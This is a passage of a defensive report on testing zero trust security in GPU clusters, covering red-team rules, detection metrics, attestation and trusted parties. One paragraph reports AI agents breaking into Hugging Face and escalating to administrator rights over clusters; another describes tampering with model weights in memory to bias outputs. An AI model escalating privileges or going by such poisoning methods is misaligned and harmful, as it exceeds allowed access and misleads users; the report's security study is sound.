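The test can take its targets from a definition of success by Randy Resnick, who led the Pentagon's zero trust office. In *Getting Zero-Trust Products Up to Par*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, he says that intruders should be unable to move laterally, break out of a small network segment or gain more privileges. For a cluster, testers can turn each of these into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a job from project A can read project B's checkpoint.

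It is safest to have the testers try to steal a fake checkpoint. The operator can fill a file with random data, store it under a second test tenant and give it the same protection as real checkpoints. If the testers can read the file, they have shown that the protection fails, and no customer has lost anything. The SemiAnalysis testers similarly attacked a second account of their own.

Everyone should agree on the stopping rules in writing before the test:

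- If testers see a real customer's data or name, they stop, record how they got there and report it.
- On shared equipment, they show that they could make a change without making it. Anything that would alter firmware belongs on spare hardware.
- They stop if a customer's job slows down or fails. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run on 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each loses $16,000 for every hour of work it has to repeat.
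- A few named people can halt the test at any time. Afterwards, the testers hand over a list of every account, file and credential they created, and the operator confirms that all of them are gone.

Someone neutral should enforce these rules. The 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*, which describes the US Air Force's method, gives this job to a "white team" that manages the evaluation and belongs to neither side. The white team needs a way to communicate that doesn't run through the systems under test. At the organisation that never noticed CISA's intrusion, the testers read the security staff's email to check whether they had been detected, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

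Stopping rules also affect how to record the results, because a rule can end an attempt before it succeeds or a control refuses it. The SemiAnalysis testers obtained a list of 532 endpoints and went no further, but no control had stopped them. Recording that as a refusal would credit the provider with protection nobody had tested. If a rule ended any of the attempts, the access the testers gained is only the minimum an attacker could gain.

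### Measuring reach and time

Testers can calculate reach as the share of other machines they took over, the same measure that the map predicts. Suppose the map of the 128-node cluster shows that a four-node job exposes 3 of the 127 other nodes. If the testers take over a fourth node, either a control has failed or the map is missing a connection, and the operator needs to find out which. If they take over none, the map may still be right, because they may have run out of time.

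Time to detection runs from the testers' first forbidden action until a person recognises an intrusion, not just until the first alert. Paganini describes how security staff at the organisation that missed CISA's intrusion reviewed alerts the red team had caused, failed to work out whose system they concerned and dismissed them as false. Measuring only to the first alert would have made the organisation seem quick to detect the intrusion.

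The time to cut off access starts at the same first action and ends when the testers have no working access left. Disconnecting a machine may not be enough, because a credential copied from it can remain valid elsewhere. CISA's recommendations after the two tests included procedures for revoking tokens.

In a hypothetical test, the events might run like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A tester makes the first forbidden request from a job's node |
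| 10:04 | The monitoring software raises an alert |
| 10:50 | An analyst recognises an intrusion |
| 11:10 | The operator disconnects the node |
| 14:00 | The credential that the tester copied expires |

The time to detection is 50 minutes and the time to cut off access is four hours. An operator could make the result look better by reporting only the four minutes before the alert.

Whether 50 minutes is fast enough depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder can copy a one-terabyte checkpoint out through a 10-gigabit connection in a little over 13 minutes, so the theft could be complete well before 10:50 unless something limits outbound data. But 50 minutes might be fast enough against an intruder who needs several days to work through the rest of the cluster.

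The report should list undetected attempts on their own line. If defenders detect four out of ten attempts, after an average of 10 minutes, reporting only the average time to detection leaves out the six they missed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was in effect an unplanned test of this kind. OpenAI's agents exploited the trust between Hugging Face's internal systems to get from a minor service to administrator rights over several clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, the attack began on 9 July and Hugging Face detected it on 13 July, two days after the agents had gained those rights. OpenAI didn't detect its own agents' part in it until 19 July.

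### Checking that the test itself works

Testers who find nothing may have faced a strong design, or they may have been careless, short of time or unfamiliar with InfiniBand. To tell these apart, the white team can deliberately allow a connection that should be blocked, such as one between the two test tenants, without telling the testers or the defenders. If the testers miss it, their failure to find other paths is much weaker evidence of a strong design.

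One planted path is useful, but several of varying difficulty are better. If the testers find four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such paths they would find is still wide, from 28% to 99%. Each planted path is a real weakness while it exists, so it should lead only to the fake checkpoint or another test machine, and the white team should verify that it has been removed.

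The test also needs controls for the defenders. The white team can trigger an event that the monitoring should certainly record, to check whether the logs work. It can also run a legitimate job that looks unusual, such as one that reads forty of its own checkpoints in a morning. If the defenders cut that job off, they may be disconnecting anything unfamiliar instead of judging whether it is an attack.

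DISA planned a similar check for a training programme. While the exercise was still under way, AFCEA reported that a control unit would join the final qualification stage alongside the defenders who were learning to work with zero trust technology. The organisers wanted to know whether the qualification setup itself was suitable.

### First without warning, then together

Defenders watch their screens more closely when they know a test is under way, so measuring time to detection requires a test they don't expect. But secrecy slows repairs, because the people who could fix a fault don't learn of it until the test ends.

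The red team assessments that CISA (2024) describes have two phases. First, the team imitates a state's hackers for a long period without notice and measures how long an intruder could stay on the network. Then it works directly with the defenders and administrators on what it found. Microsoft's own red teams likewise attack the live systems behind Azure and Microsoft 365 without telling the engineering or operations staff, and the two sides disclose everything to each other after each breach.

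The Air Force squadron's method is a detailed version of the cooperative phase, known as purple teaming because it combines red attackers and blue defenders. It has three steps:

1. **Plan.** The teams identify the critical assets and write scenarios based on known adversaries. The squadron prefers at least 120 days' notice.
2. **Execute.** An offensive team simulates an attack, while a defensive team works with the system's regular defenders to detect it and respond. Everyone stays in constant communication.
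3. **Remediate and retest.** The teams fix the fault together and immediately run the same attack again.

The squadron argues that a test that only detects problems helps no one. It promises to get from a discovered weakness to a proven fix "in hours, not weeks", though it is describing its own service and gives no figures. Still, retesting after the fix is a clear improvement on an ordinary penetration test that ends with a list of faults and a promise to repair them.

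Repeating the same attack after a repair can miss an incomplete fix. The Grafana dashboard would have passed an exact repeat, even though its first repair changed only the display. A retest should therefore also include a different route to the same target, and an ordinary job in case the repair broke something customers need.

Repairs during a test also improve the final score. If testers find eight faults and the operator fixes all of them before the last day, the report can truthfully show no open faults. A reader should see both the number of faults found and the number still open at the end, because the first shows how the operator normally configures its cluster and the second shows how well it can fix faults.

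### What the Navy tested in Flank Speed

Flank Speed is the US Navy's office cloud, built on Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365, with more than 560,000 users. The Pentagon's zero trust office sponsored two purple-team assessments of it. PEO Digital, the Navy office that developed the service, says the first assessment covered the 91 target-level activities in the summer of 2023 and the second covered all 152 activities in the spring of 2024.

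The second round took two months to prepare and a month to carry out. Flank Speed met all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. MeriTalk reported the same total of 151 the following year, so the last activity was still unmet.

Ten organisations took part, including one that appears only in the version by Turner (2024), in *Department of the Navy’s Flank Speed service sets new standard*. Half of them had built, supplied, run or defended the service:

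- PEO Digital designed and developed it with US Fleet Cyber Command.
- Navy Network Warfare Command operated it.
- Navy Cyber Defense Operations Command defended it.
- Microsoft supplied the cloud.

The others were the Navy's chief information officer, the Navy engineering centre NIWC Atlantic, two Army testing and analysis organisations, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The sponsor also had a stake, since its job is to get the whole department to adopt zero trust by 2027.

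A month of testing with outside specialists is far stronger evidence than a self-assessment. In AFCEA's *DoD Implements Zero Trust With Comprehensive Evaluation*, Resnick criticised relying on a single red-team attack and asked for "three weeks or a month". Few organisations can easily arrange such a test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, reported in fiscal 2022 that shortages of people and resources limited the red teams able to imitate hostile states.

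However, the score is harder to interpret than it looks. PEO Digital says the assessors combined attacks with service demonstrations, but not which activities they checked by which method. Some activities concern policies or planning, which nobody can attack, so demonstrations were probably unavoidable. The published result also doesn't separate the activities that passed at the first attempt from any that passed after a repair.

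### A vendor in the room and six months of training

Microsoft's participation helped because the company runs the layers beneath the Navy's own settings. It can explain an odd result and repair a fault that the Navy can't reach. Tamanu Lowkie, a zero trust lead in the Navy's information office, credited the success partly to "being able to test with your partners".

But Microsoft also influenced what counted as evidence. It wrote a guide to configuring its products for all 152 activities, and Microsoft's *Embracing Zero Trust* (2025) describes that guide as instrumental in showing how Flank Speed could achieve each one. A vendor that helps to define a passing configuration may overlook the same weakness in the guide and in the product. There is no sign that Microsoft weakened the test, but its involvement makes the result of 91 out of 91 less independent than one from Resnick's ideal, a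 Pentagon team that doesn't depend on a vendor's claims about its product.

An operator can keep most of the benefit by limiting the vendor to supplying documentation and logs before the test and helping with repairs afterwards, while other people choose the targets and score the attempts.

Staff training also makes the result harder to interpret. According to Microsoft's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy proves security benchmark years ahead of schedule*, military personnel trained on the system for six months before the test, which enabled them to detect and stop every attack. That is a good reason to train staff, but it means the result depends on the team's preparation as well as the architecture.

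DOT&E has found elsewhere that its red teams have difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained people actively defend systems that use zero trust concepts. Because those missions had both trained defenders and zero trust concepts, the finding can't show how much either contributes alone.

An inside test can separate the strength of the design from the skill of the security team if the testers record whether a rule blocked each failed attempt automatically or a person noticed and intervened. A storage gateway that protects another project's checkpoint should refuse a forbidden request even when nobody is watching. If most attempts failed only because an analyst stepped in, the operator has a good security team and possibly a weak design. Repeating part of the test on an ordinary night shift, without six months of preparation, would also help.

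DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported in *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)-Related Enterprise Information Technology Initiatives* that only one of the modernisation efforts it covered, a classified office cloud, had undergone operationally realistic testing in fiscal 2024. Those efforts included zero trust. The report doesn't mention Flank Speed, so it doesn't evaluate the Navy's assessment, but it shows how unusual a month-long attack test was.

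### From an office cloud to a GPU cluster

Flank Speed's result is somewhat relevant to the people who use a GPU cluster, because they log in from laptops, read email and open dashboards much as the Navy's staff do. The cluster's operator needs the same skill at recognising a stolen account. The Navy's voluntary use of hard tests is also worth copying, as is its habit, which MeriTalk reports, of testing an environment before reconfiguring it, because the earlier result makes the later one easier to interpret.

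The Navy's published results are much less relevant to what happens once a job is running. A tenant on rented bare metal has administrator rights on every host they rent, whereas a Microsoft 365 user has no such rights on the server that stores their documents. The results also don't cover an InfiniBand backend shared by several customers, or a DPU that might trust the machine it is supposed to contain.

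In GovCIO Media's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*, a Navy official says the architecture becomes simpler "when we abstract away the hardware layers". A customer of an office cloud can do that because the cloud company manages the hardware. The operator of a GPU cluster manages the hardware itself, so it has to test those layers. Some Flank Speed servers are outside Microsoft's data centres and may be a closer comparison, but the published score has no separate figure for them.

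### What a pass supports

One successful attack can refute a security claim. If a job reads the fake checkpoint, the claim that jobs can't read other projects' checkpoints is false. A series of failed attacks is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value for which that would happen only 5% of the time:

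(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After thirty failures, the success rate could therefore still be as high as 10%, or 9.5% if calculated exactly.

A real intruder may not stop after one attempt, so the last column below shows what the remaining uncertainty could mean for one who makes 20:

| Failed attempts in the test | 3/*n* | Exact upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that limit |
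|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 18% |

The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out these worst cases. A vendor that reports 30 failed attacks therefore hasn't shown that an intruder is extremely unlikely to succeed.

Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. If testers try six approaches five times each, and every repeat fails for the same reason as the first, they learn about as much as from six attempts. The upper limit is then 39% instead of 9.5%. Thirty attempts against nodes with identical software may count as one if they all exploit the same feature.

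The bound works best for one narrow question about many machines. If testers pick 30 of 1,000 nodes at random and find that none exposes its DPU to the host, they can be 95% confident that at most 93 of the 1,000 do. That is still a lot of nodes, so it makes sense to check a setting like this on every node by script and save the testers' time for attempts that require skill.

The formula doesn't apply to Flank Speed's result of 91 activities met out of 91. An activity is a requirement, and one activity might involve twenty attacks or none. The published accounts don't give the number of attacks attempted, so nobody can calculate a bound from them.

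An operator could state the result of a good test like this: "In March, testers with administrator rights on hosts they chose spent three weeks trying to read a planted checkpoint that belonged to another tenant. They made 30 attempts using 12 approaches, and all failed. Automatic rules refused 28, and staff stopped two. The testers found four of the five paths we had planted." A buyer can learn much more from this than from "passed a zero trust penetration test", including that the test did not cover theft by the provider's own staff.

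The test result also describes the cluster only as it was in March. A new tenant, a software update or an engineer's temporary key can open an attack path the next day. In September 2024, Air Force Materiel Command promoted the Air Force's Cloud One platform as "pre-enabled" for zero-trust compliance. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a breach 26 months later. The Air Force's description wasn't a test result, so the breach doesn't discredit testing, but experts told Bernstein that it shows zero trust is a moving target.

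Operators can automate the simplest attempts and repeat them after every change. A small job could request the fake checkpoint each night and raise an alarm if it succeeds, so the operator would know by morning. A year of refusals would show that one important rule was in force each night, but it wouldn't count as 365 independent attempts, because the job makes the same attempt each time.

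## What can be proved about firmware and hardware, and what must still be trusted

A nightly job that requests a fake checkpoint tests the storage gateway's rules only if nobody has tampered with the gateway itself. Someone who had altered its firmware could make it refuse the test job every night, log each refusal correctly, and release real checkpoints to anyone who sent a secret code. Even an excellent access policy and excellent identity checks would not prevent this.

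Every enforcement point in a cluster has this weakness. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a particular worry because it works below the operating system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that company researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. According to the paper, a compromised BMC can give an intruder hidden, lasting access to a whole fleet. Querying a machine doesn't prove that it is uncompromised, because altered software can fake the answer.

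### From a measurement to a key

Attestation gets around this by having a chip sign a record of what the machine started. Suppose a node needs the key to an encrypted checkpoint:

1. **Measurement.** As the node starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. In a common method, the chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, hash of next component). Software can add to this value but can't reset it without a restart, so malicious code that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it.
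2. **Signed report.** The service that holds the key sends the node a random number. The chip signs that number and the measurement with its own private key. The random number stops an intruder from reusing last month's report. The report can also include the node's public encryption key, so that an intruder can't pass off a healthy machine's report as their own.
3. **Comparison.** A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and the measurement against a list of known-good values.
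4. **Decision.** If everything matches, the policy decision point admits the machine or releases the key.

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware protects from the host. The model's weights stay encrypted outside the virtual machine. Any change to the kernel, the drivers or the program that serves the model changes the measurement, and the production keys are then unavailable until someone records and approves the new measurement.

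Attestation becomes part of zero trust only when its reports are used to decide whether a node gets access, since an operator can collect perfect reports and never act on them. An auditor can easily test this by starting a spare node with a harmless change to its kernel and requesting a checkpoint key, which the service should refuse to release.

### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report shows that a genuine chip recorded the start of software with certain fingerprints. The software may still be dangerous.

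Approved firmware can contain flaws. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, cites a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that let intruders bypass the login remotely and received the maximum severity score of 10. A BMC with that version would run exactly what its maker had signed, so its measurement would match the approved one. The operator therefore has to keep removing flawed versions from the list of known-good values.

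The known-good value can also be wrong. If an intruder inserts malicious code before anyone calculates the fingerprint, every infected machine will match the list. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference therefore treats the environment where developers build the protected software as a component that needs its own design principles. A customer who buys the list instead must trust the vendor's judgement of what is good. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), for example, advertises a database of 15 million known-good firmware images.

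Some settings may not be measured at all. The security firm NCC Group found a possible example when it audited Google's Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI models on private data from people's phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it wasn't clear whether some programs relied on configuration packages that Google's log of approved software didn't track. If they did, a program with the right fingerprint might still read a setting that turned a protection off.

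The code that checks attestation can have mistakes too. The auditors found a function that would report success if it had no successful attestation results to check. They didn't expect this to happen in normal use, but recommended that the function fail in that case.

Finally, a measurement taken at start-up doesn't detect later changes to software or data. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in a GPU's memory. The effect was so large because the bit was in the exponent of a weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a small weight by 65,536.

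Later attacks of the same type went further. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that two teams used memory faults on NVIDIA cards to take full control of the host. Their attacks worked only with the IOMMU off, which was the default BIOS setting. The IOMMU limits the memory that a device can reach. A verifier that also required evidence that the IOMMU was on could have rejected such a host.

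### A model altered in memory

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of tampering with a model after the usual checks had finished. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research describes an "integrity gap" between the model that someone verified and loaded and the state in memory that produces the answers. A component with enough privileges can change the weights once they are in host or GPU memory. The file on disk still matches its fingerprint, so checking it again wouldn't reveal the change.

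The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (何映辰, 2026) describes two results. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate care. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and users see no sign of it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the compromise as invisible to traditional security controls.

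Less noticeable changes may be more useful to an intruder. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes a warning from the research that a small change could bias a model towards writing code with weak certificate checks or choosing an unsafe software package. An operator could send the model fixed test questions and compare its answers with those from another machine, but this would probably miss a change that affects only one narrow topic.

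The demonstrated attack requires privileged access to some component. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host, including its operating system and drivers. The demonstration is therefore evidence of how much damage a break-in can do, not of how easy it is to break in. This is directly relevant to a design that claims to assume breach.

NVIDIA's spokesperson replied, according to 何映辰, that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The protections could plausibly stop an intruder on the host, because a confidential virtual machine prevents the host from accessing its memory. They wouldn't stop an intruder who controls software inside the virtual machine. A buyer should ask whether the protections are on, since a GPU that supports them can also run without them.

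Both companies benefit from alarm about this problem. Eclypsium sells firmware checks, some under the heading *Zero Trust for Enterprise Hardware*, and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA sells GPUs with confidential computing, and *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had launched a safety platform for AI agents a month earlier. Two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings, which is good evidence that the problem exists but isn't evidence that either company's products solve it.

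### What Apple and Google let outsiders check

Apple and Google both run AI services that are supposed to keep users' data away from the company's own staff. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension in June 2026 to Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Both companies rely on attestation, but they offer outsiders different amounts of evidence:

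| | Apple's service on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute at its launch in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | All programs, promised for public inspection | Fingerprints of the server programs, in a public ledger |
| Hardware | A tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service | Factory-set keys tied to Google's Titan security chip |
| Who can examine a server | Outside researchers, promised access to live servers in a research mode | Google and the auditors it admits |
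| Outside review | An open programme that pays researchers for flaws | An audit by NCC Group, commissioned by Google |

A published fingerprint makes it hard for Google to deny later which version of a program it approved, but it doesn't show outsiders what the program does. They can learn that if the program itself is published, but someone still has to read it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software that runs beneath Apple's virtual machines, so researchers can inspect that layer too.

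Apple's design is stronger as described, but as of June Apple had promised much of the supporting evidence without yet providing it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and it names no outside auditor. Google's design had already been through a long audit.

NCC Group's ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work and reported 11 findings, none worse than medium risk:

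- Three were medium. Two of these could let an attacker exhaust the memory of a program that uses Google's connection software. The other was that the timing of messages might reveal who had sent a request.
- Four were low, including weaknesses in how the service verified keys from Android phones.
- Four were informational, such as the possibility that Google and its relay companies could together identify a user.

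Google told NCC Group that it was fixing the memory problems, and argued that traffic from many users already makes the timing attack hard.

The lack of serious findings is encouraging, but it doesn't apply to the AMD-based platform that protects the service's ordinary servers, which the audit excluded. The auditors weren't allowed to inspect crash records directly. Instead, Google crashed the programs on a shared screen to show that they left no copy of their memory behind. That counts as seeing the control work, although the auditors saw it through Google's own tools.

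Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the user's data as unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". Anderson and colleagues think the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data. To do so, it could make Borg Prime, the system that authorises its servers, approve a modified server.

The auditors consider this unavoidable because the chip that runs the model has to work on readable data. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

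Google planned to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence in later releases. Until an operator does that, the public has to trust the operator's claim that its servers pass their checks.

### From a single request to a month of training

Apple and Google designed these systems for inference, in which a finished model answers a request. An inference server can run a small, fixed set of programs and discard the user's data after answering. Google allows no shell access to its servers, so nobody can log in and run commands, and Apple frequently restarts the software that handles requests.

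Researchers on a training cluster log in to nodes and change their code every day. If the measurement covers their code, someone has to approve a new value for every change. If it covers only the firmware, kernel and drivers, the operator can keep the list of approved values short, but a poisoned package in the training code won't show up in the report. For most clusters, it is probably more practical to measure only the firmware, kernel and drivers and use separate controls for the code.

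On rented bare metal, the tenant chooses the operating system and the operator maintains the firmware, so neither can produce a complete list of known-good values alone. The operator can check the firmware before admitting a server to its network, and the tenant's own key service can check the operating system before releasing a checkpoint.

The number of machines is less of an obstacle. A cluster of 576 nodes has 165,600 pairs, and checking each pair separately would be a burden. At Google, Borg Prime verifies each server's attestation and then issues it a short-lived token, which the server presents to other servers. With the same approach, a training cluster would need only 576 checks per round, but the system that issues the tokens would become extremely powerful.

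A long training run is harder to protect because measurements taken at start-up go out of date. If an intruder changes a driver in memory on the second day of a 30-day run, a report based on those measurements will still look correct for the remaining 28 days. Eclypsium suggests deploying its checks in "the window between training runs", which would be too late for the run that just finished.

An operator could restart and remeasure the nodes once a week. If that took 15 minutes on 4,608 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $2,300, or 0.15% of a week's computing, plus any work lost since the last checkpoint. Cost alone is therefore a poor reason never to do it.

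But a restart repairs less in training than in inference. An inference server reloads the approved weights, which removes any change made in memory. A training job saves the change in its next checkpoint and continues from there. The operator can't compare that checkpoint with a known-good value, because nobody knew in advance what its weights should be. To check them, the operator would have to repeat part of the run on other machines, and even untampered runs can differ slightly if calculations happen in a different order.

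Signed firmware, a hardware ledger and releasing keys after attestation therefore suit training clusters well, but a public proof of exactly which program handled the data does not.

### The parties that stay trusted

Attestation replaces trust in a machine with trust in the people and companies behind the report. In any such design, a buyer still depends on most of these:

| Trusted party | What it could do if dishonest or compromised | What can limit it |
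|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build in a hidden way to copy data, or lose control of the keys that sign reports | A second chip from an independent company that also has to confirm the software |
| Firmware signer | Sign altered firmware that every machine accepts | A public log of every version it signs |
| Keeper of the known-good values | Approve a malicious build | Outsiders who rebuild the software from its source and compare |
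| Identity provider | Give an intruder's machine or job a valid identity | Short-lived credentials and a record of each one issued |
| Policy engine | Allow a request that the rules should forbid | Two people for every change of rules |
| Operators with emergency access | Read or change whatever the emergency route opens | A second person's approval and immediate notice to the tenant |

Smaller dependencies are easy to miss. For example, Google's tokens expire, so its servers must also trust the service that sets their clocks. An attacker who could turn the clocks back might make an old token valid again.

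One organisation can appear in several rows. In Private AI Compute, Google designs the AI chips, approves the software, holds the keys and runs Borg Prime. Anderson and colleagues write that data could leak only if Borg Prime, the key store or the AI chips allowed it. They say separate procedures protect each of these from a lone insider, but those procedures don't restrain Google itself.

For parts that could leak user data, Apple bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This reduces the dependence on any one company, because an intruder would have to defeat all of them to forge the evidence. But Apple approves all the software, so the user still has to trust Apple.

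An outside verifier helps only if it is independent of the company the buyer is worried about. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment* describes another Google system that can use Intel's attestation service as an independent verifier. Intel is independent of Google, but it also makes the processors whose protection the system uses. This arrangement therefore does a lot for a buyer who worries about Google but nothing for one who worries about Intel.

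The emergency row deserves the most attention in a GPU cloud. Google says no human can reach user data in its service, even in an emergency. NVIDIA's design for confidential virtual machines turns off ordinary logins but allows emergency access with separate approval. Locking a BlueField card against the tenant still leaves it under the control of the operator's staff, so they belong on the list.

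### Should the label require the list?

Nobody owns the term "zero trust", so nobody can withdraw it from an operator that fails to publish such a list. Buyers could still require one in their contracts, and auditors could add it to their criteria.

The main argument for a one-page list of what must be trusted is that readers may well take "zero trust" to mean that nothing needs trusting, and the list would correct that. It would also give the buyer something to check. If an operator leaves its identity provider off the list and an intruder gets in through that provider, the operator has made a false statement, whereas "industry-leading security" is too vague to be false. A list also shows when six rows name the same company, which is hard to see in a diagram full of product names.

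Stating what must still be trusted need not take long. Anderson and colleagues use a single sentence of a public report to name the three systems that could each expose user data.

A serious objection to the requirement is that it could penalize honest operators. An operator that lists twelve trusted parties looks worse than one that lists four, even if the first only searched more thoroughly. No list can be complete, because each chip depends on its own design tools, factories and suppliers. Operators might respond with a standard paragraph about trusting "reputable hardware partners", which would satisfy a careless auditor without identifying the parties the buyer has to trust.

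The list might also help attackers choose a target, though this objection is weaker if the list names roles and companies but not individual people. An intruder who gets inside can usually find out which system issues the credentials, but a customer often can't find out without the list.

A fixed form would deal with most of these problems. If every operator had to fill in the same six rows, nobody would gain by listing fewer, and everyone would know where the list stops. In each row, the operator should state who fills the role, what they can do alone, and who would notice if they did it.

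The requirement seems worth adopting in that format. An entry on emergency access might read, "Any two of our nine platform administrators, acting together, can open any tenant's storage. A system those nine can't change automatically notifies the tenant within one minute." Some laboratories would accept those terms, and others would keep their weights elsewhere.

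## Which evidence separates a design built for break-ins from a relabelled perimeter

By this point a buyer may have the operator's list of trusted parties, its SOC 2 report, its maturity scores and the results of a test from inside. Much of this could look the same with a relabelled perimeter. To find the parts that matter, the buyer can ask how much more likely each finding is in a cluster that is really zero trust than in a relabelled perimeter.

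Intelligence analysts have a similar problem. Heuer (1999) addresses it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of advice he wrote for analysts at the CIA. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he advises them to compare each finding with every explanation and drop the findings that fit them all. A fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. He also advises analysts to try to disprove explanations, because one finding that contradicts an explanation can outweigh many that are consistent with it.

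The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the cluster is zero trust ÷ chance of the finding if it is a relabelled perimeter

Fenton and Neil (2021) explain in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* how the likelihood ratio works in criminal trials. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

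### Findings that fit both designs

Multi-factor login is about equally likely in either kind of design, so its ratio is close to 1. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requires it on every administrative interface of the company's cloud suppliers, including the command line. Even a supplier with a completely flat backend can therefore be expected to have it, along with the SOC 2 report that NVIDIA also requires.

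Owning the right product is no better as evidence. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's reference design all but requires BlueField-3 cards, so a provider that follows it will have the cards whether or not it has locked them against the host.

Someone might also fake the work behind a certificate. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and using audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Whether or not the allegations are true, the easier it is for a relabelled perimeter to get a certificate, the closer the certificate's ratio is to 1.

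A basic control can be weak evidence of zero trust when it's present but strong evidence against it when it's absent. Suppose 98% of zero trust clusters and 93% of relabelled perimeters have multi-factor login. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of only 98% ÷ 93%, or about 1.05, but finding that it's absent gives 2% ÷ 7%, or about 0.29. That absence should lower a buyer's estimate that the cluster is zero trust from, say, 20% to about 7%. It makes sense to check for the basics, but not to give the operator much credit for having them.

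### Six findings that differ

| Expected in a zero trust cluster | What a relabelled perimeter would show instead | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The network refuses a connection from another tenant's or job's node, and a log names the rule | The connection succeeds, or fails without a record | A customer can try it; the operator or an assessor can find it in the log |
| A job can't read another project's storage, even with administrator rights on its host | The job supplies another user's number and gets the file | A customer with two projects; the operator; an assessor with a test account |
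| A running job loses access within a stated time after someone withdraws its permission | The job keeps reading until it ends, because the last check was at login | A customer, for its own jobs; the operator; an assessor |
| Provider staff need recorded approval to enter a tenant's systems | Any administrator can enter, perhaps through a shared account | The operator; an assessor who can read the access records; a customer only if it receives notices |
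| No credential is valid everywhere | One key opens every host, or one token reads every tenant's records | The operator; an assessor; a customer, for credentials on its own hosts |
| The scheduler, monitoring and management networks check each request | Anyone on the internal network can query or control them | A customer from inside a job; the operator and an assessor for the rest |

A customer can easily test the third finding by starting a job that reopens a harmless file every ten seconds, withdrawing the job's permission, and timing how long it takes to get a refusal. The job should also keep trying to read a second file that it opened before the change, because some storage systems check permission only when a job opens a file. If access tokens last 15 minutes and nobody can cancel them sooner, the operator can't honestly promise to cut off access any faster.

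An assessor can check staff access by comparing the log of entries with the approvals. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if a provider's employees can get privileged access to a tenant's logs without the tenant's permission. In KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026), Andrew Martin, who runs the company ControlPlane, recommends that emergency access be temporary, go through a central identity provider, and end with the operator rebuilding every component that someone touched. The assessor can therefore also check that each emergency entry has a matching rebuild. Martin cautions that intrusion detection can't always be trusted after a break-in, so the log may be incomplete.

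The fifth finding requires some judgement. NVIDIA asks suppliers to support long-lived credentials for outside services that need them, so finding one doesn't show that the design is a relabelled perimeter, and the assessor has to find out what the credential gives access to.

### Two clusters with identical paperwork

Suppose a buyer is choosing between clusters A and B. Both have a SOC 2 report, multi-factor login, BlueField cards and nearly the same network diagram. The buyer guesses that one in five clusters sold as zero trust deserves the label, or odds of 1 to 4. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates in real clusters.

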